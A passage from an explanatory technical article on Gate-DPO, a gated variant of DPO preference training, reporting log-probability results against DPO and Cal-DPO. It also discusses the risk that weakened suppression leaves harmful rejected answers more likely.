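Here $u$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities, $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$. Training treats $G$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gate is close to 1 at $u=0.2$, 0.5 at $u=0.1$ and 0.08 at $u=0.05$, and it can't drop below 0.007. A second version sets $u$ to the 10 per cent quantile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005. Its gate never drops below 0.44, so it limits the downward push much less.

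The gate also keeps the loss's upward push on the preferred answer from fading. Suppose the preferred answer's score is 0, the rejected one's is −3 and $G$ is 0.1. DPO would push the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, each with a force of 0.047. The gate reduces the gap from 3 to 0.3, so the preferred answer gets a push of +0.426 and the rejected one −0.043. The upward push is nine times as strong as DPO's, while the downward push is almost the same.

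The table shows the changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M. It includes Cal-DPO, an older method that adds a squared penalty to pull the preferred answer's score towards +0.5 and the rejected one's towards −0.5.

| Method | Gap | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
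| Gate-DPO, 10 per cent quantile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Both gates reversed the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood here, and with gating the preferred answers became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. However, Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same without a gate by using fixed targets for the two scores. Adding a gate to Cal-DPO raised the preferred answers' gain only from 1.03 to between 1.5 and 1.6.

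There is less evidence that the trained models write better answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models to their ungated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0 to 68.7 per cent, but all the comparisons used the same 30 prompts.

### Harmful answers and the smaller gap

The smaller gap under these limits may mean weaker rejection of answers a developer wants to eliminate. Mouiche and Bahi argue that it can instead come from better preserving preferred and unrelated answers. Their figures show both effects. The rejected answers' log-probability fell by 7.31 with the first gate and by 26.35 with DPO, so a typical rejected answer remained nearly 190 million times more likely with the gate than with DPO.

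For a single answer this may not matter. If a harmful answer had a probability of 1 per cent before training, a fall of 7.31 in its log-probability would bring it below one in 100,000. But a harmful request has many possible harmful answers, and the dataset contains only a few, so the developer relies on the downward push spreading to the others. Lowering the probability of answers outside the dataset is therefore part of the purpose of a safety dataset, although it counts as damage when the aim is to be helpful.

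With LLaMA-7B, one gated version left rejected answers slightly more likely than before preference training. When extra supervised training came first, their log-probability rose by 2.17, making them almost nine times as likely. Such an increase would be a serious failure on a safety dataset. Mouiche and Bahi explain that raising the probability of the preferred answer can also raise the probability of a similar rejected answer, once the gate has weakened the downward push on the rejected one.

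Pushing rejected answers down without limit isn't safe either. Squeezing moves probability to whatever output is already most likely under the model. If that output is a harmful answer missing from the list, training makes it more likely while the gap keeps growing. Comparing the two risks would require counting how often the trained models write harmful answers, since the gap doesn't measure this. Mouiche and Bahi leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work.

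If the list included ratings or reasons for rejection, a method could limit how far B and C are pushed down but set no limit for a dangerous D. None of the five methods does this. AFT sets its boundary by rank, and AMP protects only the best answer. The other three use the model's probabilities, so they protect a clumsy but harmless answer as much as equally probable instructions for making a weapon.
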